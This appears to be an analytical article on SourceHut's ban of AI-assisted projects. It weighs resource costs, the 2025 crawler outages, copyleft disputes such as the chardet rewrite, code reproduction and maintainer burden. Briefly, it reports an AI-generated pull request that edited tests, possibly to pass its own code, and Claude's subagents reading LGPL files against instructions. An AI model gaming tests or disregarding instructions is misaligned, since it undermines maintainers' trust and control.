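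Git repositories are the easiest part to move, because every full copy contains the project's whole history and a maintainer can upload it to practically any other forge. SourceHut also supports Mercurial, an alternative to git, and those repositories are harder to move because GitHub and Forgejo do not support it. Mercurial projects would have to convert their history to git or find one of the few hosts that still accept Mercurial.

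How well tickets and mailing lists transfer depends more on the destination. Another SourceHut installation can import most of the data with little loss, while other platforms can import only some of it. For example, Forgejo can import the git repositories, and the mailing list software GNU Mailman can import the list archives.

Moving tickets to Forgejo takes extra work. In *Status update, January 2026* (2026), a developer who had moved many projects from SourceHut to Codeberg reported leaving their tickets behind because no migration tool existed. The developer then wrote a small script, srht2forgejo, which recreates the tickets and comments from a SourceHut export but lists the person running it as the author of them all. The developer considered this "good enough", and for a personal project it probably is. On a large project with years of discussion, this would make it much harder to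 tell who had reported or decided what.

After exporting a project, the maintainer still has to give mailing list subscribers the new address and rewrite the CI instructions if the new host uses a different format. Links in documentation and other people's build scripts will still point to SourceHut. In the Go programming language, a library's web address is often part of the name that other programs use to import it, so a move can force changes in software the maintainer doesn't control.

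SourceHut suggests several places for affected projects to move. Maintainers can run their own copy of SourceHut and allow AI-assisted projects on it, or join a community that already does. That preserves the email workflow and most of the data, but someone has to maintain the server. SourceHut describes Forgejo as easier to install and points to a list of public Forgejo sites for people who don't want to run their own. These sites set their own rules, and Codeberg, which runs on Forgejo, would also reject a mostly AI-written project. A project that mainly wants to keep its mailing list could run GNU Mailman and host its code elsewhere.

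SourceHut also mentions GitHub, which it says has many features for people who use AI. For a project built around a coding agent, GitHub is probably the simplest choice, although a maintainer who came to SourceHut to avoid proprietary software may not like it. Customers who leave partway through a paid term can't count on a refund, since the April terms ruled out refunds for partial service and SourceHut announced no exception for people leaving over the AI rule.

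## Why did SourceHut act, and what do AI-built projects cost a host?

DeVault gave practical, political and ethical reasons for the ban and said the practical ones mattered least, so SourceHut would probably keep the rule even if AI-built projects cost almost nothing to host. The practical reasons are still worth checking, because customers can accept them without sharing DeVault's politics.

### What SourceHut argued

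SourceHut began its case with AI's material effects. It wrote that vibe-coded projects tend to use unusually large amounts of resources because their complicated CI configurations waste build time, their codebases are larger, and their owners commit changes often. The owners then frequently abandon them. Crawlers collecting training data cause more outages, and demand from AI has raised the price of hardware for SourceHut and its users.

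DeVault said SourceHut was taking a political position on AI, though it stays out of other disputes, because AI overlaps with software development, open source and open culture. DeVault argued that the staff are experts in those fields and so have an obligation to judge AI's effects on them and act. The staff also have firm beliefs on many issues that don't affect SourceHut's policies, such as Palestine. DeVault said a policy on Palestine would stir up controversy and create work without helping anyone, and that the staff lack the background knowledge and advisers to design a wise one.

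SourceHut's mission statement commits the company to making free software better and not exploiting its users. DeVault argued that AI companies take open-source code without honouring its licences, then charge for proprietary models and give little back. People have also used LLMs to rewrite programs to escape copyleft, which requires modified versions to carry the same freedoms when distributed.

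DeVault conceded that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that this has made open-source software more robust. Some programmers find LLMs useful for reviewing code, and many report good results when writing it. The concession is awkward for an argument based on the mission statement, since fixing security holes makes software better. DeVault didn't weigh this benefit against the licensing complaint before turning to AI's effects on the wider world.

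DeVault listed the climate first, as "the biggest concern", and compared LLMs to cars that burn fossil fuels, which are useful but which most people want to replace. DeVault also wrote that planned AI infrastructure would need about as much electricity as India. The second concern was social effects, such as lost jobs, greater inequality and government surveillance. The last was harm to people who use AI or have to deal with its output, including exhausted maintainers, programmers who lose their skills and chatbot users who become psychotic or suicidal. DeVault concluded that SourceHut's "small contribution" was to state its position and offer a platform to people who share these concerns.

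The argument from expertise works much better for licensing than for the climate. People who run a code forge know a lot about software licences but not necessarily about power grids, and DeVault admitted that many of the social and economic questions were beyond the staff's expertise. Yet the climate takes up more of the announcement than any other reason. DeVault seems to argue that software engineers can influence how institutions adopt AI, whereas SourceHut can do nothing useful about Palestine. That is a reasonable motive for acting, but it depends on SourceHut's influence rather than its expertise.

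SourceHut's complaint about resources also covers only part of its ban. The complaint concerns vibe-coded projects, but the terms prohibit even one LLM-written function and a chat client written entirely by hand, which need not cost the host anything extra. Even if SourceHut is right about every cost it lists, it needs its political and ethical reasons to justify the rest of the ban.

### Do AI-built projects use more resources?

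A coding agent can keep producing changes while its owner sleeps, and each push (an upload of new commits) may start a round of automatic builds. One person with an agent can also support six operating systems as easily as one, and then each change needs six builds.

Codeberg made the same complaint in July. It described projects with one developer and virtually no users that use as many resources as some of its largest community projects, or more. It said these projects often run heavy tests and publish large release files, and that some seem to support many platforms. Two hosts reporting the same pattern is better evidence than one, but Codeberg also published no measurements, and SourceHut had read Codeberg's announcement, so the two accounts may not be independent.

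The best public figures come from GitHub. In September 2026, more than 40% of its pull requests began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Agents started 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that agents accounted for more than half of the growth in pull requests over those six months. Other pull requests also increased a lot, though the people who opened them may have used AI in other ways.

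GitHub's figures for CI are more relevant to SourceHut's complaint about wasted build minutes. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying that customers used 500 million minutes a week in 2023, 1 billion in 2025, and 2.1 billion in a single, still unfinished week in early April 2026. A chart in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* shows completed CI runs, apparently per day, rising from between 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million in August.

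The commit counts are harder to use because they are inconsistent. GitHub reported 2.9 billion commits a month in its post about the August outage, then 7.38 billion for September. Commits are unlikely to have more than doubled in a few weeks, so the company was probably counting different things. It also said September's total was more than five times that of September 2025, which suggests nearly 1.5 billion for that month, but Daigle had put the whole of 2025 at 1 billion. Growth within a single series is more reliable, and by the August post's count, monthly commits roughly doubled between April and August.

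This activity has been expensive. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) said it had planned in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. The main reason it gave was the rapid growth of work by coding agents. One pull request can involve a dozen internal systems, including storage, search, notifications and CI, so one slow system can hold up several others. By late October, GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes (160 million gigabytes) of storage during the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026).

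GitHub still had an outage of nearly eight hours on August 17, after a critical component failed to keep up with a new peak in traffic. AI was probably not the only cause of GitHub's troubles this year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that GitHub was also moving from its own data centers to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is difficult even when traffic is steady.

These totals don't show that a typical AI-built project puts more load on a host than other projects do, because load also rises when more people start projects. GitHub published one relevant comparison, in which repositories created during the year with a configuration file for a coding agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without. EconoTimes rightly warns that the file may not explain the gap. People tend to configure tools for projects they intend to keep working on, while many new repositories get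 a few files and never change again. A small number of extremely busy repositories could also raise the average. Still, the difference is large and fits SourceHut's claim that AI-built projects get frequent commits.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is an extreme case. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that merges into Anthropic's main codebase rose from around 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. The company's CI system now checks out the code about 25 million times a day, or roughly 800 times per merged change. Anthropic replaced git with its own system, which it says needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the old servers. No SourceHut customer is likely to work at this scale, but the ratio gives some idea of how automatic testing can multiply the load from each change.

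Large hosts are rebuilding their systems to attract AI-built projects. Nesbitt reports that in November, GitHub described a new storage design that had accepted 7,200 pushes a second from 5,000 agents in an internal test on one repository. SourceHut's very small staff couldn't build anything comparable, so a few resource-heavy projects might be a problem for them.

SourceHut has not published how many AI-built projects it hosts, what share of build minutes or storage they use, or how many outages they have caused. Its AI load is probably lighter than GitHub's relative to its size, because it charges for CI and its customers tend to dislike AI. But it had only about 3,900 paying users in 2023, so a handful of projects could noticeably slow everybody's builds.

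The staff's impression may also be biased. They don't use AI detectors, so they probably learn that a project is AI-built when something draws their attention to it, such as heavy resource use. A small vibe-coded program that runs one build a week would go unnoticed. AI-built projects could therefore look like outliers "as a class" even if most used few resources. SourceHut could roughly test this without reading any code by publishing its twenty heaviest projects' share of build time and how many of those projects openly use AI.

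An abandoned project costs SourceHut less than a popular one. When people stop changing a project, most of its builds stop too, and the host is left storing the files. Abandonment is therefore a weaker complaint against AI-built projects than it sounds, though SourceHut may well resent having used machine time on software that nobody uses.

The ban should reduce this load somewhat if heavy AI users leave or stay away, but the effect may be slow and incomplete. Existing projects have no fixed deadline for moving, and a project that gives up AI may keep a very large CI configuration that an LLM wrote for it earlier.

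### The crawlers of 2025

SourceHut has documented its trouble with crawlers much better. On March 7, 2025, DeVault and Hoffmann told users that the "LLM bot crisis" had taken nearly all of DeVault's attention for several weeks but was more or less under control. But ten days later, DeVault wrote that fighting crawlers had taken 20% to 100% of his time each week for the past few months. SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week, and DeVault had to review the defences several times a day to keep that number from rising. Several high-priority tasks were weeks or months late.

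The crawlers ignored robots.txt and requested every page they could find. Many of those pages take a lot of computation to produce. A "blame" page, for example, shows who last changed each line of a file, so the server has to work through the project's history to build it. A person might open a few of these pages in a day, while the crawlers tried to fetch all of them, along with every commit in every repository.

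The crawlers were also hard to block. A website can usually stop an aggressive visitor by limiting how many requests it accepts from one internet address. These requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, and no address made more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. The crawlers also identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Any filter strict enough to stop them was likely to stop some real users too, and DeVault said this had happened to many people.

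On March 17, SourceHut (2025) opened an incident notice titled *LLM crawlers continue to DDoS SourceHut*. The company said it had put Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, on some of the parts of the site that crawlers visited most. It had also blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, so customers with servers there had to email support for an exception. The staff said they were "running out of ideas" and asked people who run automated tools to download only the changes to a repository instead of a fresh copy each time.

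A week later, SourceHut installed Anubis on its git service. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before it shows the page. One puzzle hardly delays a person, but a crawler requesting millions of pages needs far more computing power. Logged-in users skipped the puzzle, and it didn't affect git commands or other programs that connect directly. Visitors without an account needed JavaScript, an uncomfortable compromise for a company that advertises not requiring it.

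The 168.5 hours of "downtime" listed on SourceHut's status page are only how long the incident notice stayed open. Git commands should have worked normally throughout, and DeVault had described the outages as brief.

Anubis worked. In their next update, DeVault and Hoffmann reported that the crawlers were under control and DeVault could spend most of his time on real priorities, mainly a new billing system. By then, SourceHut had replaced Anubis with go-away, a similar program that can also test visitors without JavaScript. DeVault expected to need such defences for a while longer.

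The lost time is easier to value than the outages. SourceHut's standard salary was €2,800 a month at the end of 2025, so 20% to 100% of one person's time costs €560 to €2,800 a month. In early 2023, SourceHut made a profit of about $2,000 a month. The delays to other work probably did more harm than the wage cost.

It is less certain who ran the crawlers, because their operators disguised them. SourceHut inferred that they were collecting data for LLMs. This is plausible, since other administrators were complaining about the same behaviour at the same time, and Codeberg also blames AI companies for similar traffic. But the inference shouldn't extend to every traffic problem SourceHut has had since. The rolling denial-of-service attacks that DeVault and Hoffmann reported in spring 2026 could have had another source.

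The ban does nothing about crawlers, which download public pages no matter how the code was written. SourceHut's terms already prohibited collecting data for training. If anything, a forge that promises human-written code might be more attractive to a company looking for training data. Tools like Anubis and go-away address crawling directly, and SourceHut says they solved most of the problem in 2025.

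### More expensive hardware

Codeberg gave the clearest example of rising hardware prices. A type of drive it bought for €700 "only some years ago" now costs €3,700, more than five times as much, and is often out of stock. Codeberg didn't name the model or say what year it paid €700. Memory and storage prices swing widely, so a comparison that starts in a cheap year exaggerates the long-term trend.

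A rise in hardware prices is believable. Tom's Hardware describes AI data centers as "swallowing the world's memory and storage supply". Evidence on the size of the increase is thin. Backlist, a news aggregator, has an undated item on server costs rising from $40,000 to $100,000, but it doesn't specify the server. That 2.5-fold rise is compatible with a fivefold rise for one type of drive, because a server has many other parts. Neither number is good enough to estimate what SourceHut would pay.

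Even one such purchase matters to a small host. If SourceHut needed the drive in Codeberg's example, the extra €3,000 would use up a year's subscriptions from about 63 customers on the €4 plan. But a host that owns its machines pays the higher price only when it replaces or expands them, so the damage depends on how soon it has to do that.

Banning AI-assisted projects won't make drives cheaper, but it could at most let SourceHut postpone buying some, if the projects that leave were using a lot of space.

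### Would quotas or fees work better?

A host that wants to reduce load can limit the load itself or charge for it. The programmer Armin Ronacher made this point about Codeberg's rule, arguing that a host that objects to spam and abuse of resources should write rules against those.

SourceHut has dealt with heavy use of its servers before. When people mined cryptocurrency on its build machines, it started charging for CI. It banned cryptocurrency projects only later, mainly for other reasons. Around 2023, according to DeVault, a Google service that keeps copies of Go programming libraries was constantly downloading terabytes of code from SourceHut. The company threatened to block the service but didn't ban projects written in Go.

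Charging for CI keeps out people who want free computing power, but it does little to limit how much a paying customer uses. Every plan buys the same service, so someone on the €4 plan can run builds all day and pay no more than someone who runs one a month. A monthly allowance of build minutes, with a fee for going over it, would fix that. SourceHut could also limit how many builds a customer runs at once, or give lower priority to whoever has used the most time that week. Storage could have a similar allowance.

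These limits would apply to a wasteful project whether a person or an LLM had written it, and staff wouldn't need to find out which. They would also be enforced automatically, whereas the ban relies on people telling the truth. GitHub protects its servers similarly. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) said that better overload protection for git had let it serve 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78%. It can also turn away some requests when its servers are under unexpected load.

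Quotas also have drawbacks. SourceHut would have to build a system to track usage and answer requests for more time. Some human-written projects have good reasons to use many build minutes, such as an operating system that needs testing on several kinds of processor. Metering would also fit badly with SourceHut's policy of letting people pay what they can afford. When it raised its prices, SourceHut (2026) kept a special price, equal to the old minimum, for people who couldn't manage the new ones. An overage fee would be hardest for those customers to pay, unless staff waived it.

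Still, these problems seem manageable, and a quota would deal with heavy use more precisely than a ban on AI. Codeberg's approach is partly a compromise between the two. Its informal guidelines target projects that use far more resources than their developers could have needed working by hand, and it expects to tolerate small AI-written experiments in practice. A quota alone wouldn't satisfy DeVault, because it would let an AI-built project stay if it used few resources.

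## Do LLMs harm free software?

SourceHut's complaints about how LLMs affect free software concern training, copyleft, the ownership of models and the burden on maintainers. All of them have some truth, but only the complaint about training comes close to justifying a ban on every use of an LLM.

### Training on licensed code

Open-source licences let anyone use, change and share a program on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, explained that this means including the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. The permissive MIT licence requires little else.

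Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require modified versions to stay under the same terms when people distribute them. A related licence, the AGPL, extends this to people who let others use the program over a network without distributing it. A company can therefore put MIT-licensed code in a closed product if it credits the authors, but can't do that with GPL code.

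A model trained on millions of projects doesn't credit their authors when it writes code. Whether this breaks the projects' licences depends on whether the model, or the code it writes, legally counts as a copy or derivative of the code it was trained on. In the US, it also depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. If training is fair use, AI companies can do it without following the licences' conditions. US courts have answered only parts of this question.

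The case closest to SourceHut's complaint is Doe v. GitHub, in which programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. They relied on a law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on this claim. It reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026).

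The ruling leaves most of SourceHut's complaint undecided. The court didn't say whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. It also refused to consider a second theory about the code used in training, because the programmers had not clearly raised it early enough, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The case also doesn't include the direct infringement claims that authors and artists have brought elsewhere. The law firm Skadden explained in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024) that the programmers couldn't make some of those claims because they had released their code under broad open-source licences. They still have two breach-of-contract claims, which may test the licences more directly.

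Two weeks later, on September 29, another appeals court ruled against an AI developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on its competitor Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence. This was the first US appeals ruling on AI training, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

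The ruling helps SourceHut's argument because it shows that training isn't automatically fair use. But Ross's product only found existing court opinions and didn't generate anything, and Law360 reported that the court described the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case". The ruling is also controversial. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argued that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. This matters for software because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a short function.

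Other cases bear even less on code. A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, but a settlement sets no precedent. The judge in that case had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic. Both sides have asked the judge to decide that case without a trial, and a hearing is set for October 21, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). None of these rulings binds courts in the EU, where SourceHut is based and where companies may mine published works unless the owner has opted out.

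If SourceHut means that training is illegal, its claim is therefore uncertain. Its moral complaint is stronger. People choose a copyleft licence because they want software built on their work to stay free, so a company that trains a closed model on that work and charges for access is acting against their wishes, even if a court rules that the training is fair use.

The best reply is that free software has always let people learn from code for any purpose, including purposes the author dislikes. In November, the blogger Danny described modern AI as the culmination of the project that free software belongs to, and doubted that the copyright concerns would matter much (*On the Cordon Sanitaire between Free Software and AI*, 2026). Danny wants the movement to campaign for AI output to be free of copyright, so that everyone can share it. That would benefit free software, but it wouldn't help authors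 who want derived work to carry the same licence.

### How often do models reproduce existing code?

The licence complaint is easiest to prove when a model reproduces somebody's code outright. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) recounts how Armin Ronacher got GitHub Copilot to produce a famous function from the video game Quake in 2021, including its comments. Quake's code is under the GPL, so anyone who pasted that function into a closed program could have broken the licence without knowing it.

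A more recent test found much longer reproductions. For *E2E-SWE* (2026), Ding, Bi and colleagues at Meta wrote descriptions of 186 existing open-source projects and asked 13 models to build each one from scratch, without access to the internet or the original code. They then split each model's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens (a token here is roughly a word or symbol) and counted how many also appeared in the original.

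Three Anthropic models stood out. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had an overlap above 50% on 24 to 30 projects (13% to 16% of them) and above 75% on 8 to 13, with a maximum of 98%. Eight of the 13 models never exceeded 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 14% but completed 61% of the tasks, compared with 68% for Opus 5, so a model can do well on this test without much reproduction. Meta's own model had the lowest peak, 11%, which is a reason for someone outside Meta to repeat the measurement.

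These rates are probably much higher than in everyday programming, because the researchers asked for programs that already existed. When someone is building something new, there is often no original for the model to reproduce. But the researchers didn't tell the models to copy, and a user who asked for a similar program would have had no obvious sign that most of the result was someone else's work.

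The rate of reproduction depends on the model, the work and the method of testing, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which adds that one exact copy may come alongside hundreds of outputs that aren't copies. Some patterns are fairly consistent, though. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models are more likely to memorize code that appears often in their training data, and that they memorized software licences most often. *CodeGenLink* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT reproduced more copyleft code when it had more context. That could be a problem for coding agents, which may read a large part of a project before they write anything.

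Software can detect some reproduced code. Copilot can compare its output with public code and block matches, though it may miss partial ones. CodeGenLink searches the web for the likely origin of generated code and reports its licence. If reproduction were SourceHut's only concern, it could require projects to run such a check instead of banning the many AI-assisted projects that don't copy anyone's code.

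### The chardet rewrite

SourceHut gave the Python library chardet as one example of people using LLMs to escape copyleft. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can display it correctly. It has more than 130 million downloads a month.

Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder form of copyleft. Closed programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep that version under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011. Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012, according to Willison.

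Blanchard had wanted to change the licence for years, because it kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of modules that comes with the language. In 2021, he wrote that he couldn't, because the code derived from LGPL code. In early 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the library from scratch, which took five days. He released the result in March as version 7.0.0, keeping the name but changing the licence to MIT.

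Corbet (2026) reported in *The relicensing of chardet* that Pilgrim came back to argue that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, since they had "ample exposure" to the original code. Programmers who want to replace a program without copying it sometimes use a "clean room", in which one team writes a specification from the original and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Pilgrim pointed out that this rewrite was not done in a clean room, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no additional rights.

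Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that the rewrite was independent. He said in a long post, *chardet rewrite controversy*, that he had started with an empty repository and told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code. Version 6 ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence, while version 7, the rewrite, narrows down the candidates in 12 steps. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, found a maximum similarity of 1.3% between the two versions. The matches were short pieces of routine code, such as import statements.

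Blanchard also acknowledged facts that weakened this defence. Claude had learned chardet's source code in training and could describe its design from memory in great detail, with some errors. Its subagents, which are helper processes that an agent starts, also read old files despite his instructions. The most serious case involved a 567-line file at the centre of the old design, which they read after Claude had written the new detection engine. Blanchard was the recorded author of 510 of the file's lines, and Pilgrim of 32.

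The similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a low score can't rule out copying from the original. The dispute prompted Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, to test what such scores can prove. They gave coding agents the full source code of six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites, with no human editing. In the main experiment, they requested a completely new architecture 54 times, and JPlag scored 42 of these rewrites below 25% similarity and six below 5%, although the agents had access to the original code throughout.

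The scores also varied between identical attempts. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical attempts produced scores both above and below 25%, so someone who wanted a low score could run the agent again. In a smaller experiment on one project, the first draft of a rewrite took a median of 18 minutes, and every rewrite passed the researchers' behavioural tests after the agent had repaired it. Those tests ran only part of each program's code, so they may have missed faults in some of the rewrites.

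None of this shows that Blanchard copied anything. Chardet's score is lower than almost all the scores in the experiment, and his argument about the architecture doesn't depend on JPlag. Willison (2026) quotes the lawyer Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to use the LGPL because nobody had identified any protected material surviving from the old one. By Blanchard's account, the German lawyer Chan-jo Jun has accepted that relicensing could be legal if the new chardet has a genuinely new architecture. Blanchard acknowledged that no court had yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

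On March 24, with version 7.3.0, chardet moved from the MIT licence to the more permissive 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution. Blanchard said this avoided the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code. People who prefer the LGPL can keep using version 6. Beasley (2026), who packages the library for the Linux distribution Fedora, said he could stay on version 6 for quite a while but expected more cases like this one.

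SourceHut described such rewrites as plainly contrary to the interests of open-source authors. That description is too strong for the chardet rewrite. Pilgrim lost the protection he had chosen, but Blanchard is an open-source author too, and had done most of the work for over a decade. Users got a more accurate library that is about 40 times faster. Blanchard also noted that free software has benefited from the old practice of reimplementation, since the GNU project began by reimplementing Unix.

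The wider worry, that LLMs weaken copyleft, is more convincing. Copyleft works partly because rewriting a program used to be harder than obeying its licence. If a company can replace a GPL library in an afternoon, it has much less reason to share its improvements. But SourceHut's ban is a poor way to prevent this. Someone who wants to escape copyleft can use another host, and the ban also excludes AI-assisted projects that keep the GPL. SourceHut could address the problem directly by refusing to host AI rewrites of copyleft code that change its licence without the original authors' consent.

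### Who owns the models?

SourceHut's complaint that LLMs are proprietary is true of the best-known coding models. Programmers who depend on Claude or GPT can't inspect how the model works or keep using an old version after the company withdraws it. That is a serious drawback for the free software movement, which tries to free people from this kind of dependence.

This objection is weaker for open-weight models, which are now good enough for substantial programming. In the test by Ding and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 42% of the projects from scratch, close to GPT-5.5's 46% but well behind the best Claude model. A programmer who runs such a model locally doesn't pay an AI company for access, and nobody can take the model away, but SourceHut's ban still covers that programmer.

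But publishing a model's weights doesn't resolve the complaint about training. Developers of the strongest open-weight models generally don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check which licences covered it. Publishing the weights doesn't prevent reproduction either, since Kimi K3's output overlapped with the original by more than 50% on four projects.

A few models have open training data. StarCoder2, a coding model from 2024, was trained on The Stack v2, a public dataset limited to code with a permissive licence or no known licence. Even this doesn't fully meet the objection, because permissive licences usually require attribution and code without a licence isn't free to copy. Datasets like this can also contain copyleft code republished under the wrong licence.

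Ownership could justify a ban on proprietary models but not open ones. But free software developers have long used proprietary tools, and SourceHut hasn't tried to stop customers from writing code on Windows. It would need another reason to treat LLMs more strictly, and the obvious one is how companies train them.

### What do AI-generated contributions cost maintainers?

SourceHut wrote that many maintainers are exhausted by "a deluge of low-quality AI generated contributions". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop" or similar. It found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January to 335 in July. Maintainers had merged only 11 of them, and only 14% of the contributors had disclosed at the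 start that they used AI.

These numbers are small for 10,000 repositories, only 76 of which had any labelled slop. The true number is certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. But the burden seems very uneven. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five cases, while two had over 40% of all cases.

Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models, was the worst affected. Its maintainers labelled 454 pull requests from 298 people and merged none of them. Some contributors took on issues that belonged to someone else, and one pull request edited the project's automatic tests, possibly to make its own code pass. Because so many people were responsible, blocking repeat offenders would not have helped much.

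The study didn't measure how long maintainers spent on review. They closed the typical rejected pull request within about six hours, but that includes the time it waited for review. If reviewing each one took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the maintainers of Transformers would have spent about 113 hours on rejected pull requests, or nearly three working weeks. A company like Hugging Face, which runs Transformers, can spare that time more easily than a volunteer can.

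The merge rate of under 1% also doesn't apply to AI-generated contributions in general, since the researchers only looked at ones that maintainers had already condemned. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found far higher average acceptance rates for agents, at 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude and 45% for Copilot.

High acceptance doesn't prove high quality, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review and that people visibly took part in reviewing only about 16%. Many of the accepted changes may come from developers who approved their own agent's work, rather than from strangers who sent unwanted code to volunteers. Raskin and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 294 repositories, in which pull requests increased in 2025 and maintainers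 merged a smaller share of them. The share fell most for one-time contributors.

Codeberg also described a loss of trust, a harm that is harder to measure. It said that people who put real effort into a bug report or suggestion are now falsely accused of using an LLM, while others tell their LLMs to hide the signs. A ban may make this worse, because accusing someone of using AI would then also mean accusing them of breaking the rules.

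Maintainers have good reason to complain about unwanted contributions from strangers, but that complaint doesn't apply to someone who uses an LLM in their own project and bothers nobody. A host could deal with the problem by backing each project's own rules and suspending people who keep ignoring them. One advantage of SourceHut's ban is that it saves every maintainer from having to write and defend a policy.

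### Bugs that LLMs find

SourceHut conceded that LLMs find real bugs but gave no figures. Each fix protects everyone who runs the software, including people who don't use LLMs.

Each report also makes work for maintainers, who have to confirm that the flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. An unfixed flaw is more dangerous once a publicly available tool can find it.

SourceHut's rule keeps part of the benefit by letting programmers use an LLM to look for security holes if they write the fixes themselves. This works well for one bug, but with hundreds, writing the fixes becomes the slow part, and maintainers may not have an LLM draft them. They would still have to review the drafts carefully, so AI-written fixes wouldn't clear the backlog by themselves, but they would probably help a maintainer with 50 open security reports. Danny goes further and suggests having AI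 read and answer the low-quality contributions too. An exception for security fixes would be a small concession for SourceHut, since it has already accepted that LLMs are good at finding the flaws.

### Do these complaints justify a ban?

The complaint about training is the only one that applies to almost every LLM, however carefully somebody uses it. If AI companies exploit free software authors, using their models rewards the companies for it, and refusing to use them is a reasonable boycott. This argument applies even if the code is good and the project wastes nobody's time. It will not persuade people who think training on public code is fair, or who expect courts to allow it.

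But SourceHut's rule doesn't follow this argument consistently. Customers may still pay for a Claude subscription and use it privately, and Anthropic earns the same fee as if they used it on a hosted project. A boycott would have to cover private use too, which SourceHut could never check. The ban on hosting AI tools fits a boycott better for tools that connect to a proprietary model than for tools that run an open one.

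## How strong are the climate and social arguments?

The climate argument, like the complaint about training, applies to almost any use of an LLM, because every answer takes electricity, even if the code is good and the maintainer wanted it. AI's electricity use is growing very fast, but SourceHut's customers account for a tiny share of it, and the ban probably prevents only a little of that use.

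### The comparison with India

SourceHut wrote that planned AI infrastructure would need about as much electricity as India, but gave no source. The most likely source is a forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, which was in the news five weeks before the announcement. The Chinese news site IT之家's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026) reported that if AI adoption stays fast, the world's data centres will add 1,935 terawatt-hours of yearly demand by 2033, nearly as much as India uses. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *До 2035 року дата-центри у США споживатимуть в 4 рази більше електроенергії* (2026) gave the same figure.

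Both stories describe the 1,935 TWh as an increase, but it is more likely the total for 2033. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, forecast that data centres would use 2,354 TWh in 2035. They already used nearly 500 TWh in 2025, so an increase of 1,935 TWh by 2033 would take them past the 2035 figure two years early. BloombergNEF might also have lowered its forecast in between.

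The other candidate is the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who reportedly wants 250 gigawatts (GW) of new electricity for data centres by 2033. Fortune (2025), which reported the goal, called building the power plants in time "almost inconceivable". Data centres drawing 250 GW constantly would use 250 GW × 8,760 hours, or 2,190 TWh, a year. 3DTested's *OpenAI's colossal AI data center targets would consume as much electricity* directly compares this goal with India's consumption.

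SourceHut didn't invent the comparison, but neither source quite supports it. The BloombergNEF number covers all data centres, including those that stream video and run online shops. In the firm's forecast for the United States, training and running AI models takes up nearly half of data-centre capacity. If that share held worldwide, AI would need about half of India's electricity in 2033. OpenAI's number is about AI, but it is one company's ambition.

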